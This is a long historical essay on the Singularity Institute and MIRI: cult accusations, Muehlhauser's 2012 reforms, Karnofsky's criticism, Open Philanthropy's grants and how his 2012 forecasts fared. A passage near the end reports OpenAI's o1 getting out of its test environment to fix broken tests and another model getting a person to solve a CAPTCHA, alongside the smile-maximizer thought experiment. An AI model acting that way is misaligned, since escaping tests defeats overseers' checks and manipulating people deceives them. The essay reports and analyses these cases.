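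Another visitor, who had spent two weekends at the house where the visiting fellows lived, said people there disagreed a great deal and were quite critical of Yudkowsky, usually on minor points. Someone had written a comparison of Singularitarians and Marxists on a whiteboard, warning that people at the house could dismiss opponents as "irrational" the way Marxists had dismissed theirs as "counterrevolutionary".

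LessWrong's 2011 and 2012 surveys also suggest that its readers didn't simply adopt Yudkowsky's views. More than a thousand people answered each one, and fewer than a tenth of them had signed up for cryonics, which he strongly recommended. In 2011 about 18 percent named an engineered pandemic as the catastrophe they feared most, and about 17 percent named unfriendly AI. In 2012 the figures were about 23 and 14 percent.

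But these were readers of a website, and the few dozen people around the institute may have agreed with one another much more. Reinhart had also become a donor, so he was not a typical visitor.

The surveys and the friendly reports also leave out people who had left. If a group drives away everybody it treats badly, those who remain will honestly say that it treats people well. The user who started the 2012 thread knew at least four people who had come across LessWrong or the institute and weren't enthusiastic, including one who found LessWrong "too pretentious". Much later, a commenter said their brother refused to engage with the arguments about AI, mainly because of Roko's basilisk and Yudkowsky's secrecy about some of his experiments. These people were put off rather than mistreated. To find out about mistreatment, somebody would have had to track down former fellows and regular contributors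 and ask why they left.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky had written about the danger in 2007, before LessWrong existed. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", he argued that any group with an unusual goal tends to become more cultish, because people favour insiders and admire their own cause too much. He compared resisting this to keeping a refrigerator cold, which takes constant power. He thought cultishness was a matter of degree, and that calling its cause "rationality" did not protect a group.

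In "Cultish Countercultishness", Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult want reassurance, which a real cult would happily give them. He argued that strange ideas and shared enthusiasm don't make a group harmful, and that people who are too afraid of looking like cultists may become unable to agree about anything. He advised looking at how the particular group behaves.

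These essays are a good reply to critics who called the institute a cult because of its strange beliefs or its supporters' excitement. They also show that Yudkowsky knew what to watch for, and the visitor to the fellows' house thought that people there took the warning seriously. They can't answer complaints about particular acts, especially the Roko affair, which came later. The man who lost his temper in the 2012 thread found it absurd that people accused Yudkowsky of running a cult when he had written such essays. But the argument of "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" implies that writing them didn't protect the institute from becoming one.

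The essays also barely discuss leaders who settle disputes they are involved in. Yudkowsky did this when he banned Loosemore and again when he deleted Roko's post. He would have been much less open to the charge if the mailing list and the website had each had a moderator who could overrule him.

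## What the institute changed in response

Yudkowsky still controlled LessWrong in 2012, but Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute. He had risen from intern to director within months, with no management experience. A LessWrong reader thought few established organizations could have handed over power like that. On 11 May 2012, the day Karnofsky published his criticism, Muehlhauser replied below it with a list of what had changed since September 2011.

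### The list of May 2012

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
|---|---|
| No strategic plan | A plan with contributions from all the staff, approved by the board |
| Very little communication about its work | Monthly progress reports and three public question-and-answer sessions |
| Little direct management | Muehlhauser followed every project and met regularly with each employee |
| No work logs | Staff shared their logs with Muehlhauser, who shared his with them and the board |
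| No donor database, or a broken one | A comprehensive database |
| Almost no record of what large projects cost | Spreadsheets for the main projects, with a summary that the board could see |
| The institute ignored its accountant's recommendations | It was adopting them and looking for a bookkeeper |
| Staff did nearly all the work themselves | Remote collaborators did most of it |
| Many of the staff hardly knew one another | They had held about a dozen staff dinners |
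| Beginners had to read the Sequences or an academic chapter | They could read a plain introduction, *Facing the Singularity*, in several languages |
| An outdated website | A new one, nearly finished |
| No conventional write-up of its main theoretical result, in decision theory | A philosopher, Rachael Briggs, under contract to write one |

Muehlhauser also mentioned more papers, tighter financial controls, neater typesetting and better use of free Google advertising. Helm, the development director, later wrote that he and a colleague had adjusted the advertising account for several months until it used the full $10,000 a month that Google offered charities.

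Some of these changes were only plans. The new website was up by late July, but Muehlhauser was still interviewing bookkeepers. He said the list showed only that the institute was improving quickly, not that it looked impressive.

The institute was already reforming slowly before Muehlhauser arrived, and he gave Amy Willey credit for those improvements. After she joined in December 2009, she set up what he called a "real" board, which began meeting monthly in February 2010. She started monthly financial reports in December 2010 and also helped cancel programmes that seemed poor value.

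### A handbook for beginners

Muehlhauser thought most of this was elementary. He wrote that the database, the plan, the work logs and the bookkeeping were "all literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". He said the solution to almost every problem had been to read what the experts say, consult people who had solved it before, and follow their advice. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

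He was answering Yudkowsky, who had claimed that the improvements "would not and could not have happened without more funding". Yudkowsky was thinking of donors who wait for a charity to improve before they give.

Muehlhauser pointed out that many of the changes had required very few resources. His list of the institute's research problems, for example, had taken him 16 hours. Papers, bookkeeping and a website did cost money, but less than some things the institute had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's AGI research and apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows.

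Yudkowsky then explained that he hadn't meant to blame the institute's difficulties on a lack of money. He said the people he had hoped would run it well hadn't succeeded, and that donations had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser and pay him to stay, long before anyone knew he would become director.

This is a good argument against cutting off a struggling charity completely, since an institute with no money in 2011 would probably have lost him, but it doesn't explain why the institute went eleven years without a strategic plan. The recovery also looks partly lucky. One reader doubted that the institute had been looking for people like Muehlhauser and Helm. Another thought the visiting fellows programme was meant to find new managers, but someone who knew the programme replied that its scoring system gave points for LessWrong posts and conference papers but none for improving the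 organization. When he first offered to help run the institute, people there told him he was "too competent" and should start another business instead.

Gerard (2012), in *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, defended the institute by arguing that this sort of incompetence is normal. He had watched the Wikimedia Foundation, its British counterpart and an Australian music association spend years learning to work as professional organizations. Each time, the changes looked obvious afterwards, and everyone felt stupid for having taken so long. But he also warned that a failing charity can harm its own cause by appearing to have claimed the field, which is close to Karnofsky's argument for withholding money.

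One reader guessed that the institute had been well below average among charities that survive, but about average or slightly better among all charities that people start. He thought most of the bad ones close because they don't have a donor like Peter Thiel to keep them going.

Yudkowsky replied to Gerard that he had read that book in 2000, when he was founding the institute. Another reader recalled that Anna Salamon had also read beginners' guides, on management and personal productivity, while she managed the fellows. So Muehlhauser was wrong if he thought nobody had opened the book. It seems more likely that nobody had both the drive and the authority to follow its advice. After talking to Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser added that several of his apparent mistakes now looked less foreseeable.

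One commenter pointed out that a charity can learn bookkeeping from a handbook, but that no book explains how to do original technical work that matters. Another asked whether people who had ignored standard advice about charities might also have ignored the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, since people can neglect their paperwork and still know their subject well.

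### The strategic plan

Muehlhauser said that in one of his first projects as an intern, he spent over a hundred hours working with everyone in the organization on its first strategic plan. The institute announced the plan on LessWrong in August 2011, in *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, as part of an effort to be more open. Muehlhauser held public question-and-answer sessions for the same purpose, and invited questions for the video session within hours of becoming director.

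The plan included a new organization to teach rationality. In a comment on the announcement, one reader imagined self-supporting courses in every major city, and thought they would be wonderful but might take over the institute if it kept them in-house. Someone replied for the institute that people there generally agreed about separating the training but were still working out how. Nine months later, Karnofsky complained that the staff spent too much time on such things. The new charity became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

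In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (late July 2012), Muehlhauser reviewed the plan's twenty goals. By a rough count of his answers, the institute had achieved or mostly achieved thirteen, partly achieved three, and made little progress on four, some of which he had always meant for later. He called the launch of CFAR perhaps the institute's most impressive achievement of the year. The institute had also taken on about six research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers, some of them full-time.

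He was open about the failures. The institute had done little to estimate the risk from AI, which he blamed on a lack of money for another researcher. Yudkowsky's popular books were on hold until a best-selling science writer could work on them. One donor had failed to pay a promised $46,000 despite repeated reminders. Overall, the institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped, largely because CFAR had taken so much effort.

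Muehlhauser had also dropped the goal of a board with five independent members because he thought a smaller board would be more efficient. He may have been right about efficiency, but independent members can overrule the staff, and outsiders had good reason to want more people who could do that.

The larger weakness of the plan was that, almost whatever happened, the institute could claim some success at goals such as continuing the Summit, improving the website and cultivating LessWrong. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

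Muehlhauser did give a date for one promise in the July review, telling readers to expect Yudkowsky's series on the open problems in Friendly AI to start in late August 2012. In late September a reader asked whether the series was still coming, and in October 2013 Yudkowsky still had many of the problems to write up.

### The conversation of October 2013

By then the institute was called MIRI and had handed over most of its public work. Muehlhauser said selling the Summit was the biggest change in the institute's operations since the conference began.

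That October, Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt met with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky at Karnofsky's request. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the meeting, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky begins by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI had a bad strategy, but that he didn't really know what it was doing or why. Few outsiders had followed the institute as closely as he had, which suggests that two years of progress reports and newsletters had not explained its strategy well.

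Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be dealing with the problem of Friendly AI, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing useful results to a careless project just before it destroyed the world, because its builders would need to have worried about safety from the beginning. MIRI was therefore holding workshops to find people who could do the research, and leaving the wider community to CFAR as far as possible.

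At the start of 2013, Muehlhauser moved MIRI's focus from strategy to technical research. He expected that nobody else would do this research and that it would attract smarter people and more interest from academics. He also thought some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build the systems. Other groups, including CFAR and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had taken over much of MIRI's other work.

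Karnofsky's three key questions were whether MIRI should mainly be preparing to build its own Friendly AI instead of publishing research for everyone, whether the technical problems it was working on were likely to be useful in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people. He didn't ask how competently MIRI was run, which had taken up much of his 2012 post. He may have been less worried about it by then, or he may have left it out because the meeting was about strategy.

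The visitors' technical doubts resembled his old ones. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, or that builders had to design safety in from the start. He thought that the more safety research people did, the later they could add its results to a system. Amodei wondered why a machine would be dangerous just because one part of it, such as its vision, was too complicated to understand.

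Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about vision learned from statistics, but he worried about the parts of a machine that choose its actions or rewrite its code. He described a hypothetical machine whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, and it passes 10,000 tests. Then it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and it covers the world with smiley faces.

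Steinhardt and Amodei thought a machine with such a crude goal would be too badly built to get that far. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood its goal. A machine can notice a false belief when it leads to bad predictions, but a wrong goal produces no such errors for it to notice.

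This reply is strong on this point, because good behaviour can't show which of two goals produced it if both lead to the same behaviour in every test. Steinhardt's best answer was that companies would need to solve easier versions of the problem long before anyone built a superhuman machine, and that researchers were already teaching programs to work out a driver's goals by watching him. But when Yudkowsky asked who was working on the more general problem of specifying goals, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone.

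### Requests and reforms

Karnofsky had asked for many of the same things since 2011. By the end of 2013 the institute had met some of them.

| What Karnofsky wanted | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answers to his three objections | Partly met | Official replies in June and July 2012, which didn't persuade him |
| Endorsements of the institute's actual arguments | Not met | Muehlhauser conceded the point but offered no statement from Thiel or Kurzweil |
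| An admission that it had fallen short, and what would change | Met | Muehlhauser's comment of May 2012 and his July review |
| Goals that outsiders could measure | Partly met | A public plan and a public review, but few firm targets |
| Harmless inventions, preferably ones that would sell | Not met | Muehlhauser argued that they would be a distraction |
| Evidence of superior rationality | Not met | Muehlhauser admitted that the staff had often overrated themselves |
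| Work that matched its goals | Met | CFAR took over the training in 2012, and MIRI turned to technical research in 2013 |
| More publications | Met | More peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, and many self-published reports in 2013 |
| Better controls and a public account of the theft | Partly met | New controls before his post, and a short statement after it |

On several points the institute argued instead of changing. Yudkowsky denied that tool AI was an easy solution, and in 2013 he still doubted that testing could make a superhuman machine safe. Muehlhauser disputed Karnofsky's use of achievements to measure rationality. He also defended the years spent building a movement, although that same month he told donors he had been fighting since becoming director to shift from that work to research. Although he was defending a policy he had already decided to end,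 the two positions are consistent if the movement had been worth building and was now large enough.

Karnofsky's 2012 post probably didn't cause most of the reforms, because the plan, the new staff, the progress reports and the decision to separate the training all came before it. Muehlhauser had read a draft of the post, but that can't explain a plan from the previous August. The post clearly prompted the official replies, and probably the public statement about the theft. It may also have strengthened the case for the turn to research, though Muehlhauser gave other reasons for that and his donors were already asking for it.

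Earlier criticism is harder to rule out as a cause. GiveWell had declined to support the institute in June 2010, and Karnofsky had complained about its lack of endorsements and achievements in February 2011, two months before Muehlhauser and Helm arrived as interns. But much of Muehlhauser's list concerns things that no outsider could see, such as work logs and staff who hardly knew one another. He said that when he first saw the institute from the inside, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. New staff members' embarrassment at what they found explains those changes better than public criticism does. The 2009 theft probably explains some of the earlier changes, since Muehlhauser had heard that people insisted on some monitoring of funds afterward.

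## What later events show about the early judgements

On 24 February 2014 Jonah Sinick added a note to the top of *Existential Risk and Public Relations*. He had found that his criticism rested on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important than he had believed in 2010, and he said they no longer applied to MIRI.

GiveWell Labs had become Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky ran, by the time it first gave MIRI money in 2016. In its report on the grant, Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's odd and tactless way of presenting the danger had often put AI researchers off the subject, and that some avoided working on it because they didn't want to be linked with MIRI. Sinick had predicted both effects. But Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with having written about the problem at length by 2001, when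 hardly anyone else did. This gives some support to Carl Shulman's view that the institute did more good than harm, though nobody has counted how many researchers it attracted and how many it put off.

Karnofsky skimmed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, because its message was so close to the institute's. Instead, it received a great deal of praise. If the same arguments were received much better when Bostrom made them, Sinick was probably right that it mattered who made them. However, Bostrom also wrote more clearly, had a post at Oxford and published when machine learning was advancing fast, and any of these could explain the difference.

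### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his earlier reasoning in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any really important topic has experts. Since the experts on AI weren't endorsing the institute, he inferred that they knew of strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. His best guess at those counterarguments was tool AI. He had tried the idea on friends in technical fields, who often found it intuitive.

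He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Those people's colleagues mostly weren't interested in the danger, or were afraid of looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have particular reasons for dismissing it. After *Superintelligence* came out, he found none of the published criticisms convincing, and none of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 finally convinced him that the field he had been deferring to didn't exist, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about these questions than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

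Researchers' silence is hardly evidence against an argument if nineteen in twenty of them have never examined it. Many outsiders had treated such silence as evidence, including Alexander Kruel when he asked why other experts weren't alarmed.

Karnofsky also changed his mind about the people. In the early years he had found many of them hard to work with, prone to failing at fairly achievable goals, and worse at running organizations than most people who run one. His 2012 post left out some of his examples, as well as the fact that the staff thought they might build an AGI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. By 2016 he regarded effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, as the closest thing he had to a peer group, and many of the institute's supporters were effective altruists. Shulman's reasoning had particularly impressed him, and he accepted that MIRI's key staff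 gave positive reasons for probabilities like 1 or 10 percent instead of relying on tiny chances.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his social circle had changed too. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was the main investigator for the 2016 grant. Karnofsky thought the change had influenced him only a little. He may be right, but by 2016 he was no longer an outsider, and his 2012 criticism had been useful partly because he was one.

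He kept much of his old position. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seems logical and has no obvious flaw. He thought that much of the effective altruism community, including the people who impressed him most, paid too little attention to feedback loops. He also thought that someone with little time to investigate could very reasonably give to GiveWell's top charities instead. He didn't believe he could easily have changed his mind sooner, because he had changed it in response to new observations.

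He also did not withdraw his complaints about how the institute was run. He listed MIRI's better management as one reason his opinion of it had improved, and said it had dealt with some of his criticisms, especially of its lack of focus. That implies the criticisms were fair when he made them.

### Grants without much faith in the research

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explains the second of four general grants and lists the two that followed.

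| Grant | Amount | Opinion of the research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Serious doubts about its value |
| October 2017, over three years | $3,750,000 | Still sceptical, but saw a real chance that it would prove extremely valuable |
| February 2019, over two years | $2,652,500 | Little change, judging by the 2020 grant page |
| 2020, over two years | $7,703,750 | Much the same pros and cons as before |

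The four grants total about $14.6 million. The last grant and what remained of the 2019 grant together covered roughly 60 percent of the budget that MIRI (2020) expected for 2020 and 2021.

Before making its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy carried out the kind of review that donors had lacked in 2010. The review covered five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. Eight outside academics and four advisers took part. Two of the advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013. A staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

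Most reviewers thought the work took technical skill but weren't impressed by it, though one paper drew praise. The advisers thought a bright graduate student working without supervision might have produced a comparable body of work in one to three years. They also doubted that the work would help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to very powerful AI within twenty years.

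The review has weaknesses as a test of the early judgements. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of results that favoured newer staff. MIRI had predicted that reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, even if the work was good, so it could later call the result uninformative. The review also covers work done after critics like Karnofsky had complained. Still, MIRI was by then publishing far more mathematics than the Singularity Institute ever had, so the review gives no reason to think that the earlier critics had overlooked a strong research record.

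In 2017 a well-regarded machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The review persuaded Open Philanthropy to increase its support, although the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research". It funded MIRI mostly because the group had noticed the problem early, thought about it differently from others and might turn out to be right.

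The grants therefore don't show that Karnofsky was wrong to turn the institute down in 2012. They may show that the early donors were right to keep it going, because a bankrupt charity couldn't have improved. They can't show that his advice to withhold money worked, because most donors seem to have ignored it. The institute's revenue passed $1 million for the first time in the year he gave that advice.

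More recent donors have been funding different work, public warnings about superintelligence. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years to support these warnings (MIRI 2025). It aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million, which was enough to secure all the matching funds on offer. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, published in June 2026, thanks roughly fifty people for giving about $5,000 or more. They include Edwin Evans, presumably the man who offered with Jaan Tallinn to match donations in the winter of 2010–11.

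### The forecasts of 2012

In the 2012 post Karnofsky made several predictions that people can now compare with events.

| Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AGI will probably work as a tool | Companies first sold chatbots that gave answers, then turned them into agents |
| Launching a supposedly Friendly AGI would very probably end in disaster | Nobody has launched one |
| A tool AGI would make earlier work on Friendliness pointless | Untested |
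| The distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals will very probably come to seem meaningless or unimportant | Wrong so far |
| The institute's work will most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction | Plausible for its theory, doubtful for its warnings |

In 2016 Gwern gave two reasons to expect that people would turn tools into agents. The first is that human checks limit speed. If a person checking each decision takes up half the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole process, so going any faster requires removing the person. The second is that the person may stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern says, teams were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

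His other reason is that acting makes a program more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and when to look something up. It can also do anything a tool can, by only answering. An agent should therefore be at least as capable as a tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting helps.

By 2016, Karnofsky also had doubts about his idea of building AI as a tool rather than an agent. He thought an agent might be much easier to build because of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His tool also required people to see how a program reached its conclusions, and deep learning made him doubt that they could.

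For a few years his forecast looked more accurate than it does now. The first widely used chatbots learned mainly by predicting text, and people usually decided what to do with their answers. But developers soon gave the same models access to computers and let them carry out tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, attributes this to customer demand for agents. It also argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, regardless of what its developers want.

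*If Anyone Builds It* gives two examples of models taking the initiative. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, and another OpenAI model devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Yudkowsky and Soares picked these cases to support their argument, and two incidents can't show how often models behave this way.

The move from chatbots to agents is strong evidence against the forecast that advanced AI would be a tool by default, but much weaker evidence against Karnofsky's claim that tools would be safer. If o1 had only displayed a plan for getting out of its test environment, a person would have had to read the plan and decide to carry it out.

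The o1 case also bears on whether people can make AI safe by testing it, as Karnofsky hoped. If a model can get out of its test environment, testing is less safe than it sounds. On the other hand, people learned of the problem from a model that wasn't capable of destroying anyone. That is closer to what Steinhardt expected in 2013, when he said companies would have to deal with easier versions of the problem first.

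### What became of Friendliness theory

Developers today train a large network by adjusting it many times so that it scores better, and any aims it has come from that process rather than from a utility function someone wrote down. A theory about which utility function to write has therefore had little to apply to. Richard Loosemore, the critic whom Yudkowsky banned, had doubted that anyone would build advanced machines around utility functions. He looks right about that so far, but not about the safety he hoped a different design would bring.

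The general problem remains, although the method has changed. Training rewards behaviour, and good behaviour in tests doesn't show what goal produced it, as with Yudkowsky's smile machine. Karnofsky had expected the problem to stop mattering, but by early 2015 he considered it a real risk, under the newer name of the value alignment problem.

MIRI has been frank about its own results. From 2017 it looked for a new basis for AI that would avoid gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed" and that he didn't know whether the cause was the theory, the difficulty of the subject or the way MIRI had gone about it. The staff had kept most of this work secret. In 2011 Karnofsky couldn't tell whether the institute was hiding discoveries or had none to hide, and donors were in much the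 same position from 2017 until MIRI reported the failure in 2020.

In January 2024 MIRI (2024) said that alignment research had made little progress anywhere, "including at MIRI", compared with what was needed. It now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That summer it closed the team that worked on the most theoretical problems, according to abramdemski (2024), who lost his job there. In the comments on MIRI's (2025) fundraising post, an employee defended the team as "a slam dunk at the time". The employee also said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, but that kind of usefulness does not show that they made any machine safer.

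According to a footnote to the 2024 statement, Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should work on enhancing human minds first. This would have surprised readers of the 2012 debate, in which Yudkowsky challenged Karnofsky's estimate that a carefully checked Friendly AI would still probably end in disaster. Yudkowsky has since become at least as pessimistic. But Karnofsky thought the difficulty was a reason to look for safer kinds of software, whereas Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop.

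MIRI has also given two accounts of what it was doing before 2013. In its 2025 appeal, MIRI described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. Its 2024 history gives its primary focus from about 2006 to 2012 as building communities interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. The 2024 account fits the publication list much better, and it matches what Karnofsky complained about at the time.

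### Who shares the concern now

The endorsements that Karnofsky looked for and did not find have since partly appeared. After *Superintelligence* was published, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, spoke publicly about the danger. That same year, hundreds of scientists and public figures, and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

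The signatories endorsed much less than the institute's case. The statement doesn't mention utility functions or an intelligence explosion, and a person could sign it without having heard of MIRI. Three of the signatories were running companies that build the systems MIRI wants to stop. So the critics who called the whole subject silly look much less credible than they did in 2012, while those who accepted the danger but doubted the institute's theory look almost as credible as they did then.

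It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. Karnofsky gave effective altruists significant credit for the attention the risk had received by 2016, though he was by then funding the movement. MIRI itself thinks that ChatGPT, released in 2022, did a lot to open up the discussion. Hinton and Bengio could also see for themselves how fast their field was moving.

### The cult charge returns

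Although the Singularity now frightens John Horgan, he hasn't changed his mind about it and stands by his old sentence about "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies". In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), he recalls being the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Summit, where he debated Kurzweil in front of hundreds of believers and treated the whole thing as a joke. ChatGPT later surprised him, and some of the world's richest men adopted versions of the idea and became close to President Trump.

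Horgan also recommends Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, asks whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonization are possible or desirable, and attacks the people who promote them. According to Horgan, Becker thinks effective altruism gives tech billionaires a moral excuse for wanting more of everything.

Their political complaint deserves an answer from the billionaires. Horgan says that AI uses enormous amounts of energy, displaces workers and helps governments to watch people, and that Sam Altman's remedy for such problems is more AI. MIRI doesn't propose that remedy. Horgan doesn't mention MIRI or Yudkowsky in the essay, and by describing a single "Singularity cult" that includes Altman, he overlooks the people who want to stop Altman's work. He made a similar mistake in 2008, when he took Yudkowsky for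 a follower of Kurzweil. The institute had given up the word "Singularity" by January 2014, when Yudkowsky said in *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* that it "got overloaded".

The comparison with religion still has some merit. In 2024 MIRI continued to expect "unprecedented levels of prosperity" if people survive the arrival of superhuman machines, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if nobody ever built them. Its account still includes a kind of paradise, though a more distant one. However, outsiders now have less need to judge the warning about AI by the character of the people who first gave it, because Hinton and Bengio didn't come to the subject through LessWrong and anyone can now study how real AI systems behave.

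Horgan's essay adds almost nothing about how the institute behaved before 2014. He remembers an enthusiastic audience at one of its conferences, which is first-hand evidence, but no one disputed the enthusiasm. Becker's argument, as Horgan describes it, is about ideas and money. The open question from those years is what happened to people who fell out with the group or left it, and only someone who was there, or who tracks those people down, could help answer it.
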